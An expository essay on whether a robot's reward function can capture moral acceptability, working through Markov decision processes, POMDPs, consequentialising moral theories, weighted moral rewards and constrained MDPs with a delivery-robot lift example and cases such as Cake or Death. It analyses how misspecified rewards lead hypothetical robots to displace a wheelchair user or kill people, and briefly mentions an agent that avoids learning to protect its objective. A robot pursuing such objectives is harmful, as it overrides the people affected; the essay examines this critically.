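# Whether a robot's objective can capture what is morally acceptable

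## How robots are given objectives, and what moral acceptability means

Many autonomous robots choose what to do by optimisation. A designer fixes an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and the robot's decision procedure works out which conduct scores best on it. For a warehouse robot, the quantity might be parcels moved per hour. Robots of this kind now also work on pavements and in office corridors, among people who never chose to deal with them and who have views about how a machine ought to behave. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether an objective can capture those views, and whether it can capture what is morally acceptable where the views are mistaken.

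A simple case illustrates most of the dispute. A delivery robot is taking an urgent parcel upstairs from an office mailroom. The lift doors open on a person in a wheelchair, and there isn't room for both. The robot can ask the person to get out, or it can wait for the next lift. The case is adapted from Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), in which AJung Moon, then a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at the University of British Columbia, describes how a research team surveyed people about such encounters and programmed a robot with the answers. Building managers may soon face this problem. Mitsubishi Electric Building Solutions plans to start a service in April 2027 that connects robots to lifts and access controls in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Mitsubishi Electric to launch building-robot integration service across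 Asian markets* (2026).

### The lift as a Markov decision process

Such a problem is usually expressed mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, list its five parts. The first is a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, who is in the lift and how long until the next one. The second is a set of actions, here asking and waiting. The third is a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate these with a robot on a grid, whose attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The fourth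 is a reward function, R(s, a), which assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The fifth is a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

A policy is the rule that says which action the robot takes in each state. The best policy, by the standard of the MDP, is the one that makes this expected sum as large as possible:

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

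Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by its probability, and the subscripts count time steps.

Suppose delivery earns 10, each minute of waiting subtracts 1, and the next lift is 3 minutes away. Suppose also that γ is 1, which leaves out discounting for now, and that the person always leaves when asked. If the robot asks, it delivers at once and scores 10. Waiting would score 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot asks. It does this because its reward function has no term for wheelchair users, not because the designer was hostile to them.

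The obvious repair is to add a penalty for displacing someone. With a penalty of 4, asking scores 6 and waiting still scores 7, so the robot waits. Any penalty above 3 has the same effect. If the displaced person must also wait 3 minutes for the next lift, a penalty of exactly 3 gives that person's minutes the same weight as the parcel's. A higher penalty gives the person more weight than the parcel, and a lower one gives less, whether or not the designer had that comparison in mind.

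The penalty works only if the state records that someone was displaced. An MDP assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the state describes the lift only as "full" or "free", turning out a person and wheeling out an empty trolley produce the same record, so the robot can't be penalised for one and not the other. The designer has to add a variable for displacement and, if the penalty is applied only on delivery, keep that variable in the state until then.

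The robot's choice also depends on what the designer penalises. Suppose that people leave only 60 per cent of the time, and that after a refusal the robot simply waits as it would have anyway. Without a penalty, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. If the designer penalises only actual displacement, the threshold stays at 3. If the designer penalises the request itself, on the ground that a machine should not ask this of someone who cannot take the stairs, any penalty above 1.8 is enough to make the robot wait. The two penalties reflect different views about whether the wrong lies in displacing people or in asking them to leave, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either view.

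Discounting also changes the moral threshold, which is how large the penalty must be before the robot leaves the person alone. With γ at 0.9 per minute, a delivery 3 minutes from now is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and the three minutes of waiting subtract 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Waiting is therefore worth 4.58, instead of 7 without discounting, and the penalty must exceed 5.42. An engineer who lowered γ to make the robot dawdle less could cause it to stop leaving the person alone, even if a colleague had carefully tuned the penalty to prevent that.

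### What learning adds, and what hidden facts add

So far the robot has calculated its policy from a known model. Often the transition probabilities are unknown, but the robot can instead use reinforcement learning (RL) to find a high-reward policy by trial and error. Abel and colleagues describe a learner that starts with the states, the actions, the discount factor and sometimes the reward function, and discovers the rest by acting.

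Moon's team applied trial-and-error learning to the original lift problem. They asked eight people to rank four robot behaviours in each of twelve versions of the encounter. The person was empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, and was either already inside the lift or waiting for it; the robot's mail was urgent or not. The robot could yield, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain its urgent errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The learning algorithm then tried behaviours in each situation, receiving its largest positive reward for the one the respondents had ranked most appropriate and its largest negative reward for the one they had ranked least appropriate. Training continued until it picked the respondents' favourite every time. The team put the result on a PR2, a research robot built by Willow Garage.

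The preferences across twelve situations reduced to two rules. When the robot carried urgent mail, people most preferred that it open a dialogue and least preferred that it do nothing. When the mail was ordinary, they most preferred that it yield and least preferred that it refuse to yield. According to Robohub, this held whoever the person was, including a wheelchair user. The reward in that experiment measured agreement with eight people's rankings, but reinforcement learning would have optimised a reward for delivery just as readily. Learning changes how an engineer arrives at a policy, but it does not show that the objective is morally acceptable.

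The dialogue option shows a limitation of the MDP, which assumes that the robot can observe the full state. A robot cannot see, for example, whether someone is late for an appointment. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose true state is hidden, so the robot acts on probabilities it infers from observations. To the MDP's five parts, it adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. A POMDP policy maps the whole history of observations to an action.

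Suppose displacing someone who has time to spare carries a penalty of 1, and displacing someone in a hurry carries a penalty of 8. The robot considers the two cases equally likely. It can also ask first whether the person is in a hurry, which carries a penalty of 0.5, and take the lift only if the person has time. The person answers truthfully.

| Robot's action | Person has time | Person is in a hurry | Expected score at even odds |
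|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to leave | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Ask about the hurry first | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Wait for the next lift | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Asking about the hurry has the highest expected reward, even though the question itself earns nothing, because the answer allows a better choice afterwards. An optimal POMDP policy accounts for that benefit automatically. With these numbers, the policy matches the behaviour that Moon's respondents preferred for urgent mail. This is some evidence that ordinary tact and expected reward can agree, though they would disagree under some other numbers.

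Abel and colleagues treat morality itself as one of the hidden facts. Their formulation assumes that there is a single "true" ethical utility function, which the robot can identify only through indirect observation. The robot at the lift would then be unsure how bad displacement is, just as it is unsure about the hurry, and it would look for evidence on both. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge a computational limit. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that finding the optimal solution of a POMDP with no time limit is uncomputable in general, so real systems have to approximate.

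### Beliefs are not yet an objective

A common source of the probabilities is a Bayesian network. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1985 definition. The network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark direct dependencies. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable, and conditional probabilities give the strength of each dependency. One example in the survey links the weather and the capabilities of a ground vehicle and an aerial vehicle to the chance of putting out a forest fire.

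Three variables are enough to model the person in the lift: whether they have an appointment, whether they are in a hurry, and whether they check a watch. An arrow runs from the appointment to the hurry, and another from the hurry to the watch. Suppose half of the people in the lift have appointments, and that 90 per cent of those with appointments are in a hurry, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Of people in a hurry, 80 per cent check a watch; of the others, 20 per cent do. Before the robot observes anything, the probability of a hurry is 0.5. If the person then checks a watch, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 for a hurry, and the probability of an appointment rises from 0.5 to 0.74.

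The network alone doesn't determine what the robot should do, because it contains no actions and doesn't specify that delay is bad or that displacing people is worse. With the scores from the table added, the glance affects the robot's choice. At a probability of 0.8, asking about the hurry is worth 6.9 and waiting is worth 7, so the robot waits without speaking. A robot with the same network but rewarded only for speed clears the lift, even though it has exactly the same beliefs about the person inside.

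A Bayesian network with decisions and utilities added is called an influence diagram, or decision network, and it can recommend actions. The engineering literature can blur the distinction between the two. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues, for example, list finding the decision with maximum expected utility among the tasks that inference algorithms perform on Bayesian networks, but an algorithm can do that only after someone has supplied the utilities. More accurate beliefs will not fix a bad objective, and may only help the robot pursue it more efficiently.

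### Acceptability, acceptance and expectations

A designer setting the displacement penalty might consider what people say they want, what they put up with, or what could be justified to the person in the wheelchair. Public expectations are what people say or show a robot should do, as measured by surveys, experiments, complaints and laws. A robot's conduct is socially accepted if people tolerate or approve of it, whether or not they have good reason to. It is morally acceptable if it is morally permissible and can be justified to those it affects, even if it is not the best conduct available.

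In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, the philosopher Behnam Taebi (2016) distinguishes acceptance from acceptability for risky technologies in general. He retells the case of a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. It never told them what kind of plant it was or gave them a quantitative estimate of the risk, and it consulted places farther away but not the people who lived closest. The plant was accepted on paper, but the company could have justified very little of this process to the neighbours. Taebi also cites the worry that compensation can become a bribe, so that a community agrees for reasons that do nothing to make the project right.

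People in Britain can disapprove of delivery robots and still put up with them. *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (Business Matters, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of people in the UK said in a recent YouGov poll that the robots should not be on pavements. Yet the robots already run in seven towns and cities, and will soon run in three more. The poll figure deserves some caution because it comes through Living Streets, a walking charity campaigning for a ban, which gave neither the sample size nor the dates. Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, plays down such disapproval. He told the press that people raise concerns in theory, but that the robots blend in once they are on the street. He may be right, but people's tolerance of the robots would not settle whether they should have to tolerate them.

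What people expect of a robot can differ from what is morally acceptable, as in a case that closely resembles the lift example. In September 2025 a delivery robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. It then stopped suddenly, and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports the explanation given by the manufacturer, Serve Robotics: a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had impeded him instead, and the full stop was the robot's "fail-safe state". Many viewers of the video defended the robot. One comment defending it drew more than 2,900 likes, and Chaney received death threats. Comments on Chaney's own account were mostly sympathetic, and one objecting to companies' use of public pavements drew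 more than 7,300 likes.

Likes are poor evidence of what the public expects, as the contrast between the two comment threads shows. Even if a proper survey had found a majority for the robot, Chaney would still have been trying to get along a public pavement, and the company would still have owed him an explanation other than how many people agreed with it. The same doubt applies to Moon's pilot. Eight people are too few to represent the public, and the article does not report whether any of them used a wheelchair. It does acknowledge that a wheelchair user who cannot take the stairs may feel no obligation to leave the lift for another person, let alone for a robot.

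Public opinion is still relevant to what is acceptable. Taebi argues that ethical analysis needs it because people exposed to a risk have a right to know about it and to be heard, and because they often know things about their own circumstances that an outside analyst does not. He does not give each of them a veto, since a society that required every affected person's consent could build almost nothing. Justifying conduct to someone therefore requires less than getting that person's agreement. A robot's polite question about the hurry may be acceptable even if it may annoy the wheelchair user.

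Deciding which public to consult is also difficult. Taebi mentions wind parks that the wider population endorsed but the neighbours opposed. Rules on delivery robots show the same pattern. According to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*, Pennsylvania classes them as pedestrians, but the University of Pittsburgh, in the same state, banned them after a student found the only dropped kerb on the pavement blocked. Elsewhere, expectations reach officials as complaints. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* records that Chicago created a category for the robots on 311, its line for non-emergency city services.

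Changing how a robot behaves cannot meet every objection to it. In *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, Maloney (2026) asked fellow councillors to drop the city's food-delivery robot pilot, arguing that the robots privatise public space, create barriers to accessibility and affect local jobs. A better penalty for blocking people might partly address the accessibility objection. Changing the reward function cannot address the other two, because they concern whether the robot should be deployed at all, and its MDP does not include that choice.

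### The permissible and the best

Even where the robot's presence is not in question, judging acceptability differs from optimising. Judging acceptability means sorting the available actions into permissible and impermissible ones, and the permissible ones need not be ranked. At the lift, waiting is permissible, and asking about the hurry plausibly is too, but ordering the person out may not be. An optimiser picks the action with the highest score, so it will choose an action that scores 7.5 over one that scores 7 even if no one thinks the difference matters.

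Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe software that can search either for any policy that meets a bound, such as reaching the goal within ten steps with a probability of at least 0.8, or for the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. The bound is closer to how permission works, because many policies may satisfy it and it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

The difference would be harmless if the highest-scoring action were always permissible. Take the robot with a displacement penalty of 4, which waits when the next lift is 3 minutes away. When the next lift is 5 minutes away, waiting scores 5 and asking the person to leave scores 6, so the robot asks. It is working as designed, because a fixed penalty can be outweighed by a long enough delay. Whether this is a defect depends on what one thinks of the wheelchair user's claim, and perhaps on what the parcel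 contains.

There are five main positions on what to do about it. The simplest is that the designer has merely chosen the wrong numbers or left something out of the state, and that one reward function can represent everything that matters. This view draws on the "reward hypothesis" that goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. Defenders of constraints hold that some treatment of people should be ruled out however late the parcel is, so the robot should maximise reward only among the policies that respect that limit. Others doubt that designers can write the objective down at all, and would have the robot learn it from what people choose, say and correct. Pluralists would keep the claims of the wheelchair user and the person waiting upstairs separate and weigh them openly, rather than combine them into a single score beforehand. The fifth position is that acceptability depends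 on whether somebody can give the person in the lift a reason and answer for what the robot did, and not on the robot's objective. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, a paper on the ethics of human-robot interaction, leans this way when it calls the search for good answers "not a technical puzzle but an ongoing, adaptive project".

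## The case for one reward function

If a robot turns a wheelchair user out of a lift, defenders of a single reward function conclude that someone wrote the function badly and should write a better one. Their general thesis is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives as it acts. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions that preferences must meet for this to hold. A defender can accept such conditions and still maintain that every goal worth giving a robot meets them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas but grants that it hardly deserves the name, because it was meant to organise thinking about goals.

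Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a critical response, quotes their view that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and his colleagues regard methods that keep several objectives apart as solutions to special cases.

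Sutton has also applied the idea to morality. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, describes a 2023 conference session in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas discussed moral judgement in terms of reward. Someone might pick up their litter, for instance, partly because other people approve. Approval may explain why people behave well, but people also approve of bad conduct, and many sided with the robot that blocked Mark Chaney's scooter. A defender of one reward function must instead claim that some reward function would make a robot behave acceptably, whatever acceptable conduct turns out to be.

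### Turning a moral theory into a ranking

Philosophers have a very similar argument. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known example, ranks outcomes by total well-being, and so permits killing an innocent person whenever that produces even slightly more well-being overall. To consequentialise a rival theory is to keep the rule of choosing the best outcome but change how outcomes are ranked, so that the verdicts match the rival's. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, does this by taking whatever the rival theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank. If breaking a promise is wrong, an outcome that contains a broken promise ranks lower. "Outcome" here covers everything that would be true if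 the agent acted that way, including the act itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a harder case. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Breaking his promise is wrong according to common-sense morality, even though two broken promises seem worse than one. Consequentialisers usually reply that the ranking of outcomes can differ from person to person. On their view, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs.

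This move is easy to copy in a robot, because a reward function already belongs to one robot. A penalty whenever *anyone* displaces a wheelchair user gives the robot a reason to displace one if that stops two other robots from doing the same. Limiting the penalty to displacements by *this robot* removes that reason.

In an MDP, a simple reward function gives the robot 0 for every act that the moral theory permits in a given state and −1 for every act that it forbids. If the state records everything the theory's verdicts depend on, and the robot always has a permitted act, then a robot that maximises reward never does anything forbidden. At the lift, waiting and asking about the hurry both earn 0, while ordering the person out earns −1. The permitted acts tie, so the robot has no reason to treat one of them as required. A small reward for speed can break the tie, as long as the most the robot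 could ever gain from speed is less than 1.

### Theories that resist

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that not every moral theory fits a single complete ranking of possible worlds. He makes the consequentialiser's task as easy as he can by looking only at which acts a theory permits, ignoring its explanations, and letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise. Even so, he proves that a theory fits such a ranking only if it meets three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

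Under agent neutrality, any two agents who face the same possible worlds ought to choose the same ones. A theory that forbids each person to violate rights, even to prevent more violations by others, breaks this condition. If only you violate a right in one world and only I do in another, then under that theory each of us ought to choose the world in which the other is the violator.

The ban on dilemmas requires that in every situation at least one available act is right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions violates this requirement if the prohibitions can together rule out every available act.

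Dominance is less intuitive. It requires that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one is never right when the other is available. Brown's counterexample is a theory that permits any act producing at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best alternative. Given options worth 120, 100 and 80, the agent may choose 100 but not 80, because the cut-off is 96. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the cut-off falls to 80, so the option worth 80 becomes permissible even though the option worth 100 is still available.

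These results count against the philosophical thesis more than the engineering one. Brown concludes that theories without agent neutrality give each agent a different thing to maximise, but a designer can give each robot its own reward function. A reward function can also capture the 80 per cent theory if the state lists the available options, because the reward can then depend on the list. Brown considers rankings that vary with the options and rejects them because many would fit the same verdicts equally well, so nothing would count as *the* good. This objection does not affect an engineer, who needs only one ranking that works.

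Dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to represent. Under the scheme of 0 and −1, every option in a dilemma scores −1, which gives the robot a reason to plan ahead and avoid dilemmas. Once in one, though, it treats the options as equal and takes any of them, just as it would if all were harmless. The philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested ranking the options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and something always outranks whatever the agent does. A reward function cannot reproduce this ranking because ordinary numbers cannot be ordered in a circle. The philosopher James Dreier denies that a plausible theory contains such dilemmas. Brown also finds them implausible, and he welcomes the limits he has found, since a consequentialism compatible with every possible verdict would be empty.

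The robot's uncertainty creates a bigger gap. Brown deliberately sets probability aside and considers only what would in fact happen. A robot maximises *expected* reward, which depends on how much better one outcome is than another as well as on their order. Suppose prompt delivery is worth 10, late delivery 7 and displacing someone 0. A manoeuvre with a 90 per cent chance of prompt delivery and a 10 per cent chance of displacing someone is then worth 9, so the robot prefers it to being late. If displacement is instead worth −30, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the manoeuvre is worth only 6 and the robot accepts the delay.

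According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own duty-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when people have imperfect information. His motive is purely practical, which makes him the roboticist's closest ally among philosophers. But moral verdicts about cases where the outcomes are known for certain only rank the options. To determine how much better one option is than another, somebody has to judge how large a risk of wrongdoing is tolerable, and for what benefit.

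Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether anyone *should* consequentialise a theory, even if it is possible. Critics have long complained that the procedure gets the explanation backwards: breaking a promise makes for a bad outcome because it is wrong, not the other way round. This matters to someone who believes consequentialism, but a designer who wants a robot to behave acceptably can accept the objection and still use the reward function. The larger difficulty for the designer is that the procedure requires already knowing which acts are acceptable. It is good evidence that a reward function can represent most of what a moral theory permits and forbids, but it doesn't help someone who has yet to work out what should be permitted or forbidden.

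### Utilibot and the measurement of well-being

The numbers can come from measurement. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, sketches a household robot that maximises human well-being, beginning with physical health. He objects to safety measures that designers fix in advance, such as the restricted movements of a home-help robot called Care-O-bot, and wants the robot to work out the safest course for itself in any task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that robots cannot obey Isaac Asimov's law against harming people because they cannot apply an abstract concept such as harm. Cloos replies that his robot can read a heart monitor instead of applying the concept.

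The robot gets its beliefs from two dynamic Bayesian networks, which repeat the same variables at successive moments and add arrows from each moment to the next, so the robot can estimate how a situation is changing. The User Network combines readings from a wearable monitor with the person's medical history and symptoms to estimate, for example, the probability of a stroke in someone with high blood pressure. The Environment Network estimates the risk of household dangers, such as a fall on a wet floor, and maps where in the house they are.

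A Decision Network joins the two and adds the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their results. A planner then turns this into an MDP and solves it by policy iteration, which keeps improving a policy until no change would raise its expected reward. When the kitchen floor needs mopping, the robot picks a time when the user is unlikely to walk through, or asks whether they will be going in soon. When it detects a stroke, it calls the emergency services, transmits the person's vital signs, and gives aspirin and oxygen. The objective depends heavily on the robot's beliefs. Some strokes, for example, come from bleeding, which aspirin can make worse, so a robot with a faultless objective would do harm if its networks failed to distinguish them.

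Utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A temperature of 104°F (40°C) might score −800. Cloos argues that the scale avoids being arbitrary because healthy values are facts about the species. This reasonably defends the order of the outcomes, but not the distances between them. On these numbers, a drug that gives one patient in eight perfect health and kills the other seven has an expected utility of −750, so the robot would administer it rather than leave the fever as it is.

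A defender would reply that −800 is a bad number and that a better one is easy to find. If the fever scores 900, the robot accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of death to cure it, and if it scores 998, at most 0.1 per cent. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that whoever sets the number is deciding how much risk of death is acceptable, and that decision can't be derived from vital signs.

The first version of Utilibot looks after a single user. Cloos planned to add pleasure and pain in the second version and another person in the third, with help from game theory. The conflict at the lift, where convenience for one person inconveniences another, would therefore have had to wait for Utilibot 3.0. Even with one user, the health scale does not represent refusals. Someone who pushes away the oxygen mask registers only as a patient whose expected health has fallen. The designer could add a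 term for refusals, and the argument from consequentialising suggests that some such term would work, but the designer could not get its size from the monitor.

### Cake or Death

Abel and colleagues treat the true ethical utility function as a hidden fact in a POMDP, and would have the robot learn what matters instead of having a designer fix all the numbers beforehand. They contrast this with an earlier formulation by Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent maximises an average of the possible utility functions, weighted by how probable each currently seems. Such an agent may avoid learning, because what it learns would change the average it is trying to maximise. In the POMDP, only the robot's beliefs change and the objective stays the same, so the robot cannot make its task easier by staying ignorant.

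They illustrate the idea with Armstrong's deliberately absurd problem, Cake or Death. A robot is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who always answers correctly. If baking is ethical, baking earns 1. If killing is ethical, killing the three earns 3. The wrong act earns 0, and asking is free. The expected values are:

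- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then act on the answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The robot sensibly asks its companion. Without a companion, however, it kills. It would do so even if it put the chance that killing is ethical only slightly above 25 per cent, because wrongful killing carries no penalty. Adding a penalty of 3 lowers the value of killing immediately to 0, and the robot without a companion then bakes instead.

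An obvious objection is that the robot kills three people if the companion tells it that killing is right. Defenders can reply that the example stipulates a companion who is never wrong, so killing is right whenever the companion says it is. The story is alarming because real companions make mistakes and lie, and a POMDP can represent both. If the companion is right 99 per cent of the time and the robot initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to killing being ethical, one answer in favour of killing raises that probability to only about one in ten thousand, and a robot that had to act at that point would bake rather than kill.

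That is a good response, but it has limits. Three such answers from independent companions raise the probability that killing is ethical to about 0.49. If wrongful killing still carries no penalty, killing is then worth about 1.48 and baking about 0.51. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot needs five such answers before it kills, instead of three. A less reliable companion does not necessarily make people safer either. With the original rewards and even odds, the robot kills even if a companion who is right 70 per cent of the time tells it to bake. It still assigns a 0.3 probability to killing being ethical, so killing is worth 0.9 and baking 0.7.

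Defenders might add that any learner, human or robot, can learn ethics badly, and that a robot with fixed rules will repeat the mistakes of whoever wrote them. The question then is who should teach the robot, which Abel and colleagues leave open. They mention giving one person sole responsibility, or having the robot combine everybody's preferences.

The designer could also assign zero probability to the idea that killing is ethical. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so the robot would bake no matter what anyone told it. That seems right in this case, but in others a zero probability would leave the robot unable to learn that its designers had made a mistake. It also amounts to a prohibition that no evidence can lift, which is much of what defenders of constraints want.

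### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues invented a second problem, Burning Room, with more ordinary stakes. Someone tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route through it has a 0.7 chance of destroying the robot. The long route avoids the fire, but there is a 0.05 chance that the object burns in the meantime. The reward for fetching the object is 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. The penalty for losing the object is 10. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the person cares more about the robot and 5 if not. Asking the person which they prefer carries a penalty of 0.5.

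Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first, but their own values support this only for some of the beliefs the robot might have about what the person prefers. They value the long route at 5.7 whatever the person prefers, and the short route at 6.5 if the person prefers the object and −11 if the person prefers the robot. After asking, the robot would take the short route in the first case and the long route in the second. If the two preferences are equally likely and there is no discounting, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.7) ÷ 2 − 0.5 = 5.6, where 0.5 is the penalty for asking. That is slightly less than the value of taking the long route without asking. Asking is the better choice only if the robot is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the person prefers the object.

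The published figures also omit a possible loss. The 5.7 for the long route is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the 0.05 chance of losing 10 along with the object. Including that loss lowers the value of the long route to 5.2 and of asking to 5.35, so asking is the best option after all.

The two values for the short route are also inconsistent. The value of 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes that the object reaches safety even if the fire destroys the robot carrying it. The value of −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which assumes that the object reaches safety only if the robot survives. The table gives expected values at even odds, first as published and then with each assumption applied throughout.

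| Version of the problem | Long route | Short route | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values as published | 5.7 | −2.25 | 5.6 | Long route |
| Cost of losing the object included; object always survives the short route | 5.2 | 1.25 | 5.35 | Ask first |
| Cost of losing the object included; object burns if the robot does | 5.2 | −12.75 | 4.7 | Long route |

In the last version, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so asking loses 0.5 and gains nothing. Even in the middle version, where asking is the best choice, a discount factor of 0.97 on whatever follows the question would lower the value of asking to 5.17 and make the long route the best choice again.

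A defender can fairly say that close calls matter little, because a robot that chooses an option worth 5.2 over one worth 5.35 loses only 0.15 in reward. But the person may mind a good deal that the robot did not consult them about their own belongings, and none of the rewards in Burning Room covers being consulted.

Abel and colleagues count it as an advantage that their robot will not do just anything to get information. For example, it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This is true of a robot that already expects a large penalty for the experiments. The robot in Cake or Death expected no penalty for a wrongful killing, so it had no such protection.

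### Calculating the weight of a moral reward

If a fraction of a point can change a verdict, it is better for designers to calculate the numbers than to adjust them by feel. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, calculates one such number, the weight of a moral reward relative to the robot's original reward. He changes the environment in which the robot learns so that it earns the most reward by behaving ethically. The first step, reward specification, assigns a positive reward to acts that promote a moral value and a negative reward to acts that violate it. The second step, ethical embedding, multiplies this moral reward by a weight w and adds the result to the robot's original reward. The weight must be large enough that every optimal policy is ethical.

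His example is the Public Civility Game, in which two robots travel along a narrow path and one finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt the other robot, or carry it to a bin. Throwing it gets the robot to its destination sooner and earns a reward of 10, but has a moral reward of −1. Using the bin earns 5, with a moral reward of 1. If w is the weight on the moral reward, using the bin scores higher when 5 + w > 10 − w, that is, when w is more than 2.5. With the two rewards weighted equally, throwing would score 9 and using the bin 6.

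The weight has to be large enough for the bin to outscore every less ethical alternative, not just the most obvious one. In the game, the robot can also wait until the other has gone and then push the rubbish gently aside, which is morally neutral. If that earned 8 for speed, the bin would score higher only if 5 + w > 8, so the weight would have to exceed 3.

In the lift example, the method corrects a fault in the fixed penalty of 4, which stopped protecting the wheelchair user once the next lift was 5 minutes away. If each minute of waiting lowers the reward by 1 and the longest delay in the model is 8 minutes, any penalty above 8 makes the robot wait every time. This guarantee holds only for delays in the model, so it would fail if a breakdown delayed the next lift by 20 minutes.

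Rodríguez Soto presents his approach as robust when designers cannot control the preferences or learning methods of other people's robots. But the calculation of the weight depends on the robot's own rewards. If the robot in the game valued a quick arrival at 20 instead of 10, the weight would have to exceed 7.5, and a designer who did not know this would set the weight too low.

The method also assumes that the moral reward is right, so at the lift the designer would still have to choose between penalising displacement and penalising the request. And because the method adds the two rewards in fixed proportion, it cannot produce every reasonable compromise. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, explain that some policies are not optimal under any set of weights, even though no other policy matches them on every objective and beats them on at least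 one. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for courtesy, a second scores 4 for each, and a third scores 0 for speed and 10 for courtesy. Whatever the weights, the first or the third will have a higher weighted total than the second. The designer can therefore still get as much courtesy as possible, but not the compromise.

The guarantee holds only if the robot learns an optimal policy. Rodríguez Soto therefore uses only tabular reinforcement learning, in which the robot keeps a separate entry for each situation and mathematicians have proved that certain algorithms find the optimal policy. He tested the method on a conversational agent that learned, with simulated users, to conduct surveys respectfully while still collecting answers. A delivery robot that steers by camera along a busy pavement meets far more situations than a table could hold. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural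 networks to handle that many situations, but he acknowledges that it comes with no such proof.

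## The case for moral constraints on the objective

Even if the weight on the wheelchair user's place in the lift is carefully calculated, a robot will take that place when waiting would delay it long enough. Defenders of constraints object to allowing this trade-off at all. On their view, the objective should describe only the task, and morality should limit how the robot pursues it. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) gives two further, practical reasons for this separation. A small change to an objective can cause a large change in behaviour, as lowering the discount factor could at the lift. An objective that covers both the task and the ethics also trades one against the other implicitly, at a rate that perhaps nobody chose.

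### Limits in a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. The designer adds a cost c(s, a) to each combination of state and action, and a limit ξ on the total. "Cost" here measures danger or wrongdoing and stays separate from the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common versions. One of the most popular limits the expected total:

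maximise E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

subject to E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ_c c(s₁, a₁) + γ_c² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ ξ

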